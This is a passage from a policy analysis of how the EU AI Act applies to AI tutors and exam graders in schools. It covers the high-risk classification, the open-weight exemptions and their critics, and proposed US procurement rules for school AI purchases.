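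The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this clause more narrowly. They distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve. Only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation are high-risk under the clause, and the draft lists adaptive learning and tutoring systems as examples that fall outside it.

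The narrower reading is sensible, since a wrong choice of the next exercise does far less harm than a wrong grade. But it makes the words about steering almost redundant, and a court could reject it. In *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), the AI Accountability Lab had already focused on the education clause when it looked for undefined terms and contradictions in the high-risk rules. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

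Even under the draft, the tutor becomes high-risk if it writes an end-of-unit report that teachers use in deciding grades, or if it recommends whether a new pupil should join the beginner or advanced class. This can happen without any change to the code, because the classification depends on the intended purpose the company describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't keep the tutor out of the high-risk category if the company's advertisements show teachers grading with it.

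If the company consistently rules out using its tutor for grading and the school grades with it anyway, the school can become the provider. A head teacher who tells staff to copy the tutor's scores into the gradebook could therefore make the school responsible for risk management, documentation and testing.

#### The exam grader

The grader is clearly high-risk, so from December 2027 the company will have all the duties in the table. It will certify its own compliance, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. The Act therefore does not require the independent assessment that people might expect for a system so important to pupils.

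The open-source exemption makes the company's job harder. Providers of closed models must give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's limits and meet their own duties, whereas providers of open models are exempt. The company can test the weights as much as it likes, but if it suspects that the model marks essays in non-standard French too harshly, it may be unable to find out what training data caused this.

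If the school's computing teacher, rather than the company, downloaded the weights and built a grader for the school's own exams, the school would be both provider and deployer and would have to do all the legal work itself.

### Criticism from both sides

Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the Act could create a two-tier system, with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and minimal oversight for open-weight ones of similar ability. This is less of a worry for the most capable models, because the exemption for open models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. Enforcement is still weaker for open weights. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, which would end a closed service but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

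The gap in the rules for ordinary models matters more to schools. A company can build on a base model without receiving any documentation, adapt it without summarising the new training data, and sell it as a homework helper without testing its answers. Each exemption is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a school with a product that nobody was required to examine.

Defenders of open source have the opposite complaint. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal" because the duties on copyright and training-data summaries remain. It also criticises the Act's definition of open source for not requiring access to the training data.

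The remaining duties could deter a small public project, but mostly one that trains a model from scratch. The Apertus project, which did this, had a national supercomputer and a large team. A district that fine-tunes an existing model stays far below the one-third threshold, so it has no model duties. A volunteer who shares an AI tutor for free may also fall outside the Act, because supply under the Act must be "in the course of a commercial activity".

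A public project that builds an exam grader has more reason to hesitate. According to the 2026 amendment, complying with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. The amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies set up a simpler quality management system, an option previously limited to the smallest firms. But the EU generally doesn't count organisations controlled by public bodies as small or medium-sized companies, so a grader developed by a ministry or a state university might not qualify. These projects are the most likely to publish their work and the least likely to have a compliance department. A simpler procedure for them would be easy to justify, as long as they still had to test whether the marks were fair.

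### School procurement in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's list of high-risk school uses. Civil-rights and student-privacy laws apply, but much of the practical control comes from procurement, the process by which districts choose and buy products. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), published in June, J.B. Branch argues that states and the Department of Education could use this power much better. Branch proposes that they:

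1. set statewide rules for buying AI;
2. require an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom a system could harm and how, for high-risk systems;
3. ban or strictly limit predictive policing and similar police analytics in schools;
4. encourage schools to keep monitoring systems after purchase and prepare for incidents;
5. offer districts technical help and hold vendors to account;
6. train superintendents and other senior administrators.

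Branch cites a start-up that misused students' data after Los Angeles schools hired it, and an AI camera system at a Baltimore County school that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Neither incident involved an open-weight tutor, but they show why a district needs to check a product before buying it and plan for when it fails.

Procurement terms can cover the homework helper that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. A state could refuse to buy any tutor, open or closed, unless the supplier had taken the precautions suggested earlier for small school tutors and agreed to correct faults for the length of the contract. European schools can write the same terms into their own contracts. These terms are quicker to change than a regulation, and they would still be useful whatever the US government decided about restricting open weights.

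The protection depends on the buyer's knowledge and bargaining power. Branch notes that many districts can't evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate good contracts, which is the main argument for statewide rules. Under such rules, a small district could rely on tests that the state had paid for once. Even a strict state would miss some open models, because a teacher can download a free tutor and use it the next day without buying anything. Districts would need to apply the same checks to free software, but they could not check what pupils run at home.
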